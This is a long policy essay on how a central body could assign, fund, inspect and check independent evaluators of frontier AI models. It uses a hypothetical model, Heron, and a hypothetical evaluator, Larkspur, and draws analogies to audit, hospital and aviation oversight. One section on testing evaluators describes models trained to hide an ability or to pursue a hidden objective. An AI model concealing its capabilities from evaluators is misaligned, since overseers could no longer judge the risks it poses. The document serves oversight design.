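To compare the two systems, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that re-checks were possible. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful type of air pollution, the auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit.

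The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better group of auditors. Auditors under the new system still weren't fully honest, as they placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

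Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. One common measure of organic pollution in wastewater fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre. Plants had reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

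Proper audits and re-checks together cost an estimated $580 more per plant each year. Duflo and colleagues valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per plant, but considered the figures too uncertain to show a net benefit to society.

In a parallel trial, some plants got about three government inspections a year instead of one or two. Inspectors cited these plants more often, but the regulator did not impose significantly more costly penalties. Preliminary results showed no statistically significant fall in pollution.

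### What the experiment can tell us about AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports in the second year.

They also argue that each part depended on the others. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its auditor whatever the official fee was. If plants chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some re-checks. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution. A central body that copied only the random assignment should not expect an 80% improvement.

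Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineering college could check whether a pollution auditor had told the truth by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet, with the same equipment, about ten days later. No comparable measurement exists for Heron. If a central body paid evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator, they might all learn to use the same methods and miss the same dangers.

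The number of companies also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of developers would need an IVO. If Larkspur were one of three licensed IVOs, a random draw would give Heron's developer its favourite a third of the time. The draw would still serve its main purpose, because Larkspur couldn't win the next assignment by pleasing the developer. But Larkspur would probably deal with the same developer again, and might still want credits or early access from it, or a job there for one of Larkspur's staff.

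Gujarat's auditors may also have been unusually bad. They were small private firms, and many of them made up readings. Larger institutions, most of them non-profit, audit the state's biggest plants. Duflo and colleagues had no data on those audits, but they speculate that the reform would matter less for them because the larger institutions care more about their reputations. METR is probably more like those institutions than like a firm selling $300 audits. It would be tempted to phrase a worrying result gently or not to push for another week of testing, and a re-check would rarely catch either.

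The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on qualifications and the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and could lose their licences, yet they misreported almost three in ten readings.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of the current proposals deal with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would stop | What it would leave | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
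| No pay tied to results | A bonus for a clean report | The threat of hiring someone else next time | Illinois Act; FRONTIER Act, for yearly auditors |
| No financial interests | An auditor owning shares in its client | Friendships, job offers and perhaps consulting work | Both Acts, as above; Anthropic's June framework |
| Disclosure of funding | Hidden dependence | Dependence that everyone can see | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs; June framework |
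| Refusing developers' cash | Pressure through fees | Credits and early access | AVERI's own policy |
| Pooled funding | One developer's control over the fee | The industry's joint influence over the pool | Koivula and Tlaie; an option in the June framework |
| Assignment by the central body | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Poor matches, and favours outside the contract | An option in the June framework |
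| Compulsory rotation | A long, comfortable relationship | Shopping for a lenient successor | Koivula and Tlaie |
| Public funding | Dependence on developers' money | Dependence on their cooperation, and on politicians | An option in the June framework |

The Illinois General Assembly's Act and the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly auditors use almost the same words. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or the amount paid, depend on the audit's results. Both require the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved. By contrast, the California and New York laws only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins distinguishes from a duty to have an audit.

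The two bans are worth having, but a developer could obey both and still replace a strict auditor every year. Neither text defines "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, but it's less clear whether free computing credits or a separate business contract like Accenture's would.

The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs doesn't repeat the bans, although an IVO has the more important job. Instead, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs report their funding sources and revenue. IVOs would have to audit their own staff and leadership for independence from the AI industry. The partner who signs each report would have to certify that the IVO has no conflicts under those rules, and the IVO would lose its licence if a material change compromised its independence. The Under Secretary should copy both bans into the rules and say how they apply to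 credits, consulting and future jobs.

Assignment would be harder to add by regulation, because the bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO. Congress would probably have to change that wording. The closest provision in the July text lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment from a licensed IVO, and that clause doesn't limit the choice to the IVO the developer hired.

Anthropic's June framework goes further than either Act. It suggests that officials could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests cooling-off periods before evaluators take new jobs, and paying for evaluations with money from the government or a common industry fund. But these are mostly options. The basic requirement is that a developer engage at least one qualified evaluator that has no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts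 of interest among the people doing the review.

Anthropic's October draft bill does not seem to have made random assignment of evaluators a firm rule. After the draft became public, the company was still working out how to stop developers from shopping around for an evaluator.

OpenAI would also let developers hire their own auditors. In June, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* called OpenAI's proposal the weakest of the leading ones at separating developers from testers, because it did not include government-licensed evaluators bound by rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. The FRONTIER Act would add licensing but still let developers choose their evaluators. Even Fathom says a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than the mandatory verification it wants for catastrophic risks.

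Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed plan for pooled funding. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would select and pay the evaluators. Even $10 million would cover several AAL-2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated.

The plan relies on companies to pay voluntarily and on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked the fund's evaluators could threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to fund a register of them, so Congress could add a second fee for assessments.

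Rotating evaluators looks weak on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its audits honest, because each plant could also choose the next auditor. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal to combine rotation with a fund that chooses the evaluator is more promising. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors during the 2002 reforms, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation also has a particular drawback in AI, since a new evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work.

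Anthropic suggests that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace private ones. Public funding would end evaluators' reliance on developers' fees, but it wouldn't make them fully independent. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but still needs companies' agreement to test their models, so the law would have to guarantee access as well as funding. A government that wants its own country's developers to outcompete foreign ones may also prefer not to hear bad news about them.

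### The case for letting developers choose

Developers know their own models, and a badly matched evaluator could waste the whole assessment. If Heron's most worrying ability is in biology, a random draw might assign it a team of hacking experts. The developer may also know which evaluator has already built tools that work with its systems, which an official with a list of licensed firms might not know.

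Trust is another good reason to let developers choose their evaluators, given how much an evaluator may see. A developer that has worked safely with one firm for three years has evidence about its security that an application form can't provide. If an assigned evaluator leaked Heron's weights, the developer would bear the loss despite having had no say in the choice.

Letting developers choose their evaluator is also faster. When a release is days away, a developer can call a firm that already has a contract, cleared staff and working logins. If officials started looking for an evaluator at that point, the search could use up the time for testing. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could make the search longer by reducing the already small number of eligible firms.

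These are good arguments against drawing any evaluator at random for each release, but they are weaker against assignment in general. A central body could draw only from firms with the right specialism and security, and do it a year ahead so that the contract and logins were in place before Heron was ready. It could keep the same firm for two or three years, then draw again. The developer could reject one firm for a stated reason, such as a past leak or work for a competitor, and the central body could publish how often each developer did so.

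Heron's developer could still hire any other evaluators it liked, but it would know that a firm it could not drop would also report on the same model.

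## How a central body checks work it did not do

Even if the central body itself chose the evaluator, it would receive a report about Heron without having seen the tests. A clean report could mean that Heron is safe, that the tests were too weak to find the danger, or that the evaluator was lenient with the developer. The report might read exactly the same in all three cases.

The value of a clean report depends on how often the evaluator misses dangerous models. Suppose 10 in every 100 models are dangerous and evaluators never raise a false alarm. An evaluator that misses one dangerous model in ten will clear 91 models, one of them dangerous, so a model it clears has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. An evaluator that misses nine in ten will clear 99 models, nine of them dangerous, so a model it clears still has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. The evaluator doesn't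 know its own miss rate, so it can't report it. The central body has to estimate that rate in other ways, some much more expensive than others.

### Reading the report and the files behind it

The easiest tool to use is a rule about what the report must contain and who must sign it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, an IVO's report must cover its scope, the period, the materials reviewed, the methods and any deficiency it found. The partner who signs the report certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material.

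A signature gives a named person a reason to be careful and makes a lie easier to prove later. It does little about a partner who sincerely believes that an afternoon of tuning was enough. The Under Secretary could make the signature more useful by requiring partners to certify specific facts, such as the exact version of Heron, the number of days the team had with it and the number of attempts per task. A partner is less likely to be honestly wrong about these facts than about whether an assessment was adequate.

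Officials can learn more from the working papers. The developer and the IVO must each keep the unredacted report and "materials supporting the report" for at least five years, and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. An official could read the transcripts of Heron's failed hacking attempts to see whether the model lacked the skill or its tools kept crashing. Earlier drafts could show that a finding became milder after a call with the developer. But a transcript that undermines the report isn't obviously material "supporting" it, so the regulations should list all transcripts, drafts and correspondence with the developer as supporting materials.

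The bill is weaker on the yearly compliance audit. The developer must keep the auditor's report, but the auditor does not have to keep its working papers or show them to anyone. One clause gives officials access only to a redacted version of the report. But a general clause on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever they publish. Congress should settle which clause applies.

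Even complete files record only the tests the evaluator ran, so an official who reads them needs enough experience to notice a missing test.

### Inspecting the evaluator

An inspection covers the firm as well as its reports. Inspectors choose several finished assessments, read the files, interview the people who did the work and ask how the firm handles disagreements or sets its partners' pay. The July text requires rules for the "licensing and oversight" of IVOs but doesn't mention routine inspections. The Under Secretary could probably require them under the bill's general power to make necessary rules.

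After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect financial auditors this way. It annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors review only parts of selected audits. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, they found that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence, down from 46% in 2023. Those figures probably overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

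The best evidence that inspections improve audits comes from countries whose governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors with clients listed in the United States. In a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspectable auditors were better to start with. However, governments did not block inspections at random, so something else about those countries could explain part of the gap.

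Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied investors instead. They used the staggered start of inspections to compare companies, and found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises once the inspection regime covered a company's auditor. Investors apparently trusted the reported earnings more, although trust isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies did not seem to treat the PCAOB's public reports as a useful guide to audit quality when choosing auditors. The reports left out the board's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls unless the firm failed to fix them within a year. If AI developers reacted the same way, Larkspur, the invented IVO, would lose little business after a critical inspection unless officials restricted its licence.

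Inspections also lose much of their value when a firm knows which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people KPMG had hired from the board. They then reworked some of the files, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In AI evaluation, inspectors and evaluators would come from the same few dozen organisations, so the central body should keep secret which files it will inspect until the day of the inspection and limit how soon its inspectors can join a firm they inspected.

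PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards. An inspector of AI evaluators could show that Larkspur ignored its approved plan, but would have less basis for finding fault if Larkspur had followed a weak plan.

### Testing the evaluator with a known model

The central body could use planted abilities to check licensed evaluators as well as applicants. It might train one copy of a model to hide its ability to find software flaws, leave another copy unchanged, and ask Larkspur to assess both without telling it which is which. The central body would then see directly whether Larkspur missed the hidden ability in the altered copy and whether it raised a false alarm about the unchanged one.

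Anthropic ran a similar blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the exercise shows that such tests are practical. It also suggests that the central body should vary how much access it gives evaluators in these tests. Otherwise, it may blame an evaluator for failures caused by the developer's limits on access.

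The evaluator must not be able to tell that it is being tested. This is feasible when evaluators work through a remote connection, because the central body could, with the developer's help, substitute its own model for one version of Heron. It is much harder when the assessment includes interviews and internal records, because nobody could fake a whole company's staff and files. Evaluators may also learn to recognise planted abilities, which researchers usually create with a little extra training.

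### Repeating the work, and doing it differently

Re-performance means repeating all or part of an evaluation. The central body might rerun 20 of Larkspur's 100 hacking tasks on the same version of Heron, with the same tools and budget. A large gap between the results could mean that Larkspur was careless or made up results, although some difference is normal because a model's answers vary from run to run.

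The computing needed to repeat a test may be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168, so a dozen such runs would cost about $2,000. Skilled staff and working access to the model cost far more. Repeating the test on Heron also requires the version that was assessed, in working order and with its safeguards off. The July text requires the parties to keep reports and supporting materials, but doesn't clearly require the developer to preserve that version.

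Re-performance can't correct a bad choice of test. If Larkspur's tasks were too easy or didn't cover the relevant danger, repeating them perfectly would miss the danger too. Having a second evaluator design its own assessment is the most expensive check, but it can find dangers the first evaluator never looked for. Suppose each evaluator misses 30% of serious dangers. Together they will miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but they could still miss 30% if they use the same tests and assumptions, so the central body should choose a second evaluator that works differently from the first.

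The FRONTIER Act would allow both kinds of check through "ad hoc assessments". The Under Secretary could require a developer to obtain one, or a licensed IVO to prepare a report, at any time. Either could be used to reproduce or validate earlier findings, check whether the developer had made the recommended fixes, or follow up on a significant change in risk, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model.

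This power is strong, but the text requires little by default. The new assessment need not come from a different IVO, so Heron's developer could ask Larkspur to validate its own findings. The text sets no minimum number of new assessments and no deadline, and doesn't specify who pays when the Under Secretary orders an IVO to do the work. A busy Under Secretary might never use the power. The regulations could require new assessments of a random sample of reports every year, plus reports that look suspicious, each done by an IVO that had no part in the original.

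### How many reports to check

Suppose a central body receives 20 reports in a year and four are bad, meaning that a competent repeat of the evaluation would reach a materially different conclusion. The body picks three reports at random and repeats those evaluations perfectly. The chance that all three reports are good is (16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18), or about 49%, so it has about a 51% chance of finding at least one bad report. Real checks are imperfect, so the table adds a version in which each check has only an even chance of exposing a bad report.

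| Reports re-performed, out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one bad report, with perfect checks | With checks that catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 28% |
| 6 | 79% | 49% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% |

If officials check three of 20 reports at random and find no problems, they shouldn't conclude that the other 17 are sound. They can catch more problems by picking reports with warning signs, such as a very short test or a sudden change of evaluator. They should still pick some at random, because an evaluator that knows the warning signs can avoid showing them.

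Checks can also deter bad reports if evaluators expect to lose by being lenient. Suppose Larkspur would gain $2 million by softening a report, perhaps through a renewed contract, and would lose $20 million in future business if officials caught it. Leniency stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. If the central body checks 15% of reports and a check catches a bad report half the time, the chance is 7.5%, and Larkspur's expected loss is $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it would gain. To make leniency unprofitable, the central body would have to check more than 20% of reports or catch more than two-thirds of the bad reports it checks.

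The calculation assumes that Larkspur is cheating deliberately, cares only about money and would lose $20 million. Lennox and Pittman's finding gives reason to doubt the last assumption, since clients may not leave a firm that officials criticise. Developers who want a lenient evaluator might even prefer such a firm. The threat would also do little about honest overconfidence, where the evaluator doesn't think there is anything to catch.

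Checking every report is easier in frontier AI than in most industries because there are so few developers. If five companies needed an IVO and each received two reports a year, the legal minimum, the central body would have ten reports to check. Re-performing all ten would cost about $10 million a year at $1 million each, roughly the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-2 audit. If these checks caught half the bad reports, Larkspur would face a 50% chance of getting caught, five times the break-even rate. Checking every report may be affordable even if the true cost is several times higher. Finding enough qualified people who did not work on the first assessment would be harder.

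### What repeat surveys found in American hospitals

Hospitals must meet federal safety conditions to receive payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Most do so through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) checks the accreditor by sending state inspectors to a sample of the same hospitals within 60 days.

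GAO's *Medicare* (2004) examined 500 of these repeat surveys from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed them at 123 (78%). It did worst on the physical environment, which includes fire safety, where it missed 87 of 107 serious deficiencies. In that area, it relied partly on hospitals' self-assessments.

The Joint Commission partly blamed the timing of the visits and differences in how inspectors interpreted the rules. CMS had tried to allow for the timing by asking whether each problem probably existed when the accreditor visited. The deficiencies were only about 2% of the 11,000 requirements that state inspectors checked, which is reassuring about the hospitals, but the accreditor still missed most of the serious problems. The sample did not represent all accredited hospitals, so the 78% applies only to those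 in the study.

CMS judged the accreditor by a different figure, the "rate of disparity". It took the number of hospitals where the state found deficiencies, subtracted the number where the accreditor found comparable ones, and divided the result by the number of hospitals in the sample. For the 500 hospitals this gives (157 − 34) / 500, or about 25%, above the 20% that normally triggered a review of an accreditor. GAO showed that the measure could be misleading. If state inspectors found deficiencies at 14 of 79 hospitals and the accreditor found none of them, the rate would be 18%, which counted as satisfactory.

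A central body for AI could easily make this mistake. Suppose it repeated 20 of Larkspur's evaluations and found that three of the models were dangerous, all of which Larkspur had cleared. The disparity rate of 15% would look tolerable, even though Larkspur had missed every dangerous model in the sample. The central body should publish the share of known problems that each evaluator missed. It should also publish the number of known problems, because three cases are too few for a precise rate.

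CMS had also cut its sample from 5% of accredited hospitals to about 1%. It could do little about a poor result, because the law gave the Joint Commission's hospital programme a special status that CMS could not take away.

State inspectors were an imperfect standard for comparison. Those in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their surveys, while those in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and Louisiana's found none. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states. In a 1979 report, GAO had already judged the states' survey work unreliable compared with the accreditor's. Officials therefore need a way to decide which result is wrong when a repeat evaluation disagrees with the original. Planted models help because the right answer is known in advance.

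CMS later tried watching accreditors at work instead of repeating their surveys. In a pilot, CMS observers scored 30 surveys in fiscal 2019, and the agency resumed an improved version in fiscal 2024. Observation costs less than a full repeat and shows how inspectors reach their conclusions. But people work more carefully when someone is watching. GAO had already noticed this problem with nursing home inspections. An official who sat with Larkspur's team for a week would probably see more careful work than usual.

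Congress has since ended the Joint Commission's special status, and the commission now needs CMS to renew its recognition, which runs until July 2030 (CMS 2025). Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress* found that accreditors were still overlooking problems with fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. In June 2026, CMS tightened the rules again, citing accreditors that sold consulting to the facilities they accredited, often just before a survey, and some that warned facilities of a visit (CMS 2026). MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* reports that the new rule redefines the disparity rate, expands repeat surveys and provides for public plans to correct poor performance.

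Two decades of repeat surveys exposed the accreditors' failures but did not end them. Gujarat's auditors improved much faster, but besides being re-checked, they were randomly assigned, paid centrally and given bonuses for accuracy, whereas American hospitals still chose and paid their accreditor.

### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf, because it can't employ enough engineers to check everything and the manufacturers' staff know the designs best. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed how little the FAA knew about a system its delegates had helped approve.

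The system, called MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In both crashes it reacted to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, after its first safety assessment, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to judge it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Of these employees who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% reported such pressure. A House committee later published the survey.

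Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and companies face fines for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA also can't delegate certain decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The reforms dealt mainly with design approval and did not fix the FAA's wider oversight. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. That June, the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators the agency had been too hands-off, relying too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA had taken back the final safety check of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019. In September 2025 it returned part of that job,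 with the company and the agency doing the checks in alternate weeks. This let the FAA compare Boeing's findings with its own.

Boeing's delegates worked for Boeing, whereas an IVO would be a separate organisation, so the case is evidence against a weaker arrangement than the one in the FRONTIER Act. It still matters for AI because the FAA's ignorance was as dangerous as the delegates' lack of independence. An honest IVO could assess Heron in March and not know that the developer gave Heron new tools in May. The IVO would have a duty to correct its clean finding, but it could not do so until it learned of the change.

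The limit on delegating critical features is worth adopting. A central body could leave routine assessments to IVOs but take part directly whenever a model crossed a danger threshold for the first time or a developer relied on an untried safeguard. Its staff would then see the cases where experience with older models was least useful.

### How much skill the central body must keep

A central body that can't run an evaluation can't re-perform one, build a reference model or tell whether a well-written file records thorough work. It also needs that skill to act on a bad result. The FRONTIER Act would require a technical assessment, using any relevant methods the Secretary of Commerce had published, before the Secretary could issue a final order suspending Heron. In a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Without its own testers, the department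 would have to rely on Larkspur's findings if the developer disputed them.

The required team could be fairly small. If re-performing one report took six people two months, ten reports a year would take ten full-time staff. Inspections, reference models and research on new methods might double or triple that. These are rough guesses, but hiring 20 to 30 good testers would be much easier than staffing an agency to assess every model from scratch.

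Britain is the best equipped of the three main jurisdictions. AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so it could already repeat much of what private evaluators do if developers agreed to give it access.

The EU has more legal power but less testing capacity. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on policy, research funding and other parts of the AI Act. The office can hire outside experts, which lets it evaluate more models than its own staff could, but it still has to judge work it did not do.

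In the United States, CAISI has worked on a much smaller budget. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the discussion draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't include one for supervising IVOs. The Act's fee on large developers covers only their register.

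Money alone won't solve the staffing problem. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Universities can't match the pay, and governments usually can't either. But governments can offer access to several companies' unreleased models, which few private jobs do, and short secondments for specialists who don't want a government career. Secondments can create conflicts of interest, so a specialist on loan from Larkspur shouldn't check Larkspur's reports.

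### Letting the government test instead

If the central body needs skilled testers anyway, it could do the assessments itself instead of using private evaluators. Two bills in the current Congress would have a central body do some or all of the assessments.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte, Trahan | Gottheimer, Lawler | Hawley, Blumenthal |
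| Who tests | Licensed IVOs | National Security Agency (NSA) | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| When | Continuously, with no hold on release | Before release, for 30 days, or up to 60 | On a schedule the department would set |
| What release depends on | A published report from the developer | Generally, following the NSA's recommendations | Taking part and handing over requested material |

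Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, developers would give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer argues outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

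He is right about clearances in at least some cases. An evaluator may need classified facts to judge whether Heron's answer about a weapon is correct and useful. A private biology laboratory without those facts could mark a dangerous answer as wrong, or never think to ask the question.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Josh Gottheimer objected the same day that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

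The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is a broader bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for frontier models. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also arrange "blind model evaluations" where feasible, though the bill doesn't define the term.

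The bill would require a developer to take part in testing and supply what the department asks for, but it sets no passing score. Heron could do terribly in the tests and its developer could still release it, as long as the developer had cooperated. The bill is therefore narrower than Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests when it describes pre-market approvals inside an energy agency. The programme would mainly produce evidence for Congress, including a proposal for permanent oversight within 360 days, and would expire after seven years.

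Direct testing removes much of the problem discussed in the rest of this section. Officials would see Heron's answers themselves, and no developer could threaten to hire a different evaluator. The Energy Department already runs some of the world's most powerful computers. The NSA's workload also looks manageable at first. If five developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, fewer than two reviews would be under way on an average day.

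Some weeks would be harder than the average suggests, because rival companies often release models close together and the bill also covers substantial modifications. The bill would permit release if the government failed to finish its review in time. That protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed NSA would end up letting models through without a finished review. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill authorises no money and leaves it to the Energy Secretary to propose funding later.

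Government testers have their own reasons to be lenient or to test for the wrong things. The NSA might want to use the abilities it finds. Hatheway, writing in May about an earlier White House plan, objected that intelligence agencies would concentrate on national security and neglect issues such as privacy and the integrity of information. She would rather fund a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits that publish their methods. Outsiders cannot check classified tests, and public employees can miss things too, as the hospital inspectors in Louisiana did. If the NSA cleared Heron by mistake, the public would have no second report to compare.

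A single test before release is also not enough, no matter who runs it. Daniel Ho of Stanford told lawmakers to combine such tests with reports of harmful events after release, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act would do more of this than either rival bill, through continuing assessments and incident reports.

The two approaches are easier to combine than their sponsors imply. Government testers could handle the questions that require secret information and repeat the most important private assessments, while IVOs examined the company's practices throughout the year. If Larkspur cleared Heron and the NSA found a month later that Heron could help build a weapon, officials would have reason to question Larkspur's assessments as well as Heron's safety.

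## What happens when an evaluation is poor or its findings are ignored

If Larkspur evaluated Heron and the NSA found a month later that the model could help build a weapon, Larkspur would be the obvious one to blame. But Larkspur might have reported the danger to the developer, who did nothing. An evaluator that did bad work should lose money or its licence, though neither penalty will fix the model. When a developer ignores good work, officials need a way to make the developer fix the model, and punishing the evaluator would only discourage future warnings.

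### An adverse report, day by day

Suppose Larkspur finds that a well-known trick gets past Heron's biology filter in ten minutes. It recommends a new filter and, until that is ready, accepting biology questions only from verified laboratories. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, the deadlines for the next steps would be as follows.

| Day | Step | Maximum fine if the developer skips it |
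|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkspur sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously | Not applicable |
| 14 | The developer tells Larkspur in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations | $1 million a day |
| 21 | Larkspur gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Not applicable |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and Larkspur's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report | $1 million a day |
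| None set | The developer replaces the filter | None listed |

A faster timetable applies if Larkspur learns something between reports that overturns an earlier finding. It has seven days to file a supplemental report, which must assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The developer and Larkspur then get seven days each to respond, and the Under Secretary receives both responses by day 21. The 72-hour limit for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce applies throughout.

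The public would learn less than the Under Secretary. The developer must publish Larkspur's report but not Larkspur's opinion of the developer's reply, so readers would learn that the filter was weak but not whether anyone had fixed it. No one has to publish supplemental reports, so Larkspur could withdraw a clean finding in May while the March report stayed uncorrected on the developer's website. Congress could fix each problem with one sentence of legislation.

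### Between advice and an emergency

The last row of the table shows the bill's biggest weakness. The developer might reply on day 14 that it will replace the filter in Heron's next version, due in eight months. If Larkspur calls this inadequate on day 21 and the developer accurately passes that opinion on by day 30, the developer has met every deadline, but the trick still works. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check on the filter, and the developer would face fines for refusing it, but the assessment would only confirm a known flaw.

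The violations that lead to fines in the July text include failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing the deadlines above and lying in the report to the Under Secretary, but not failing to carry out a correction. One clause mentions developers' "corrective action obligations", but the text doesn't create any. The list of violations also seems to contain a numbering mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which places no duty on developers, and omits the next one, on keeping records.

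Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), found the same gap in the June discussion draft. A developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's advice. Bullock wrote that officials could try to fill the gap by regulation, but courts have grown sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording, so Congress would do better to write the power into the law.

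The July text requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could oblige a developer to fix certain faults. However, that phrase appears among the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to developers. The list of violations also refers to parts of the Act and not to regulations, so it is unclear whether breaking these rules would lead to a fine.

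The developer's own safety framework is probably a better basis for enforcement. A developer that breaks its framework faces fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Under Secretary sets the minimum contents of every framework. The Under Secretary could require each framework to include a promise to carry out an IVO's corrections by a set date, or to satisfy the IVO with an alternative. If Heron's developer then left the filter unchanged, it would break its framework. It might still challenge the rule in court, but the fine would rest on a duty that Congress plainly wrote.

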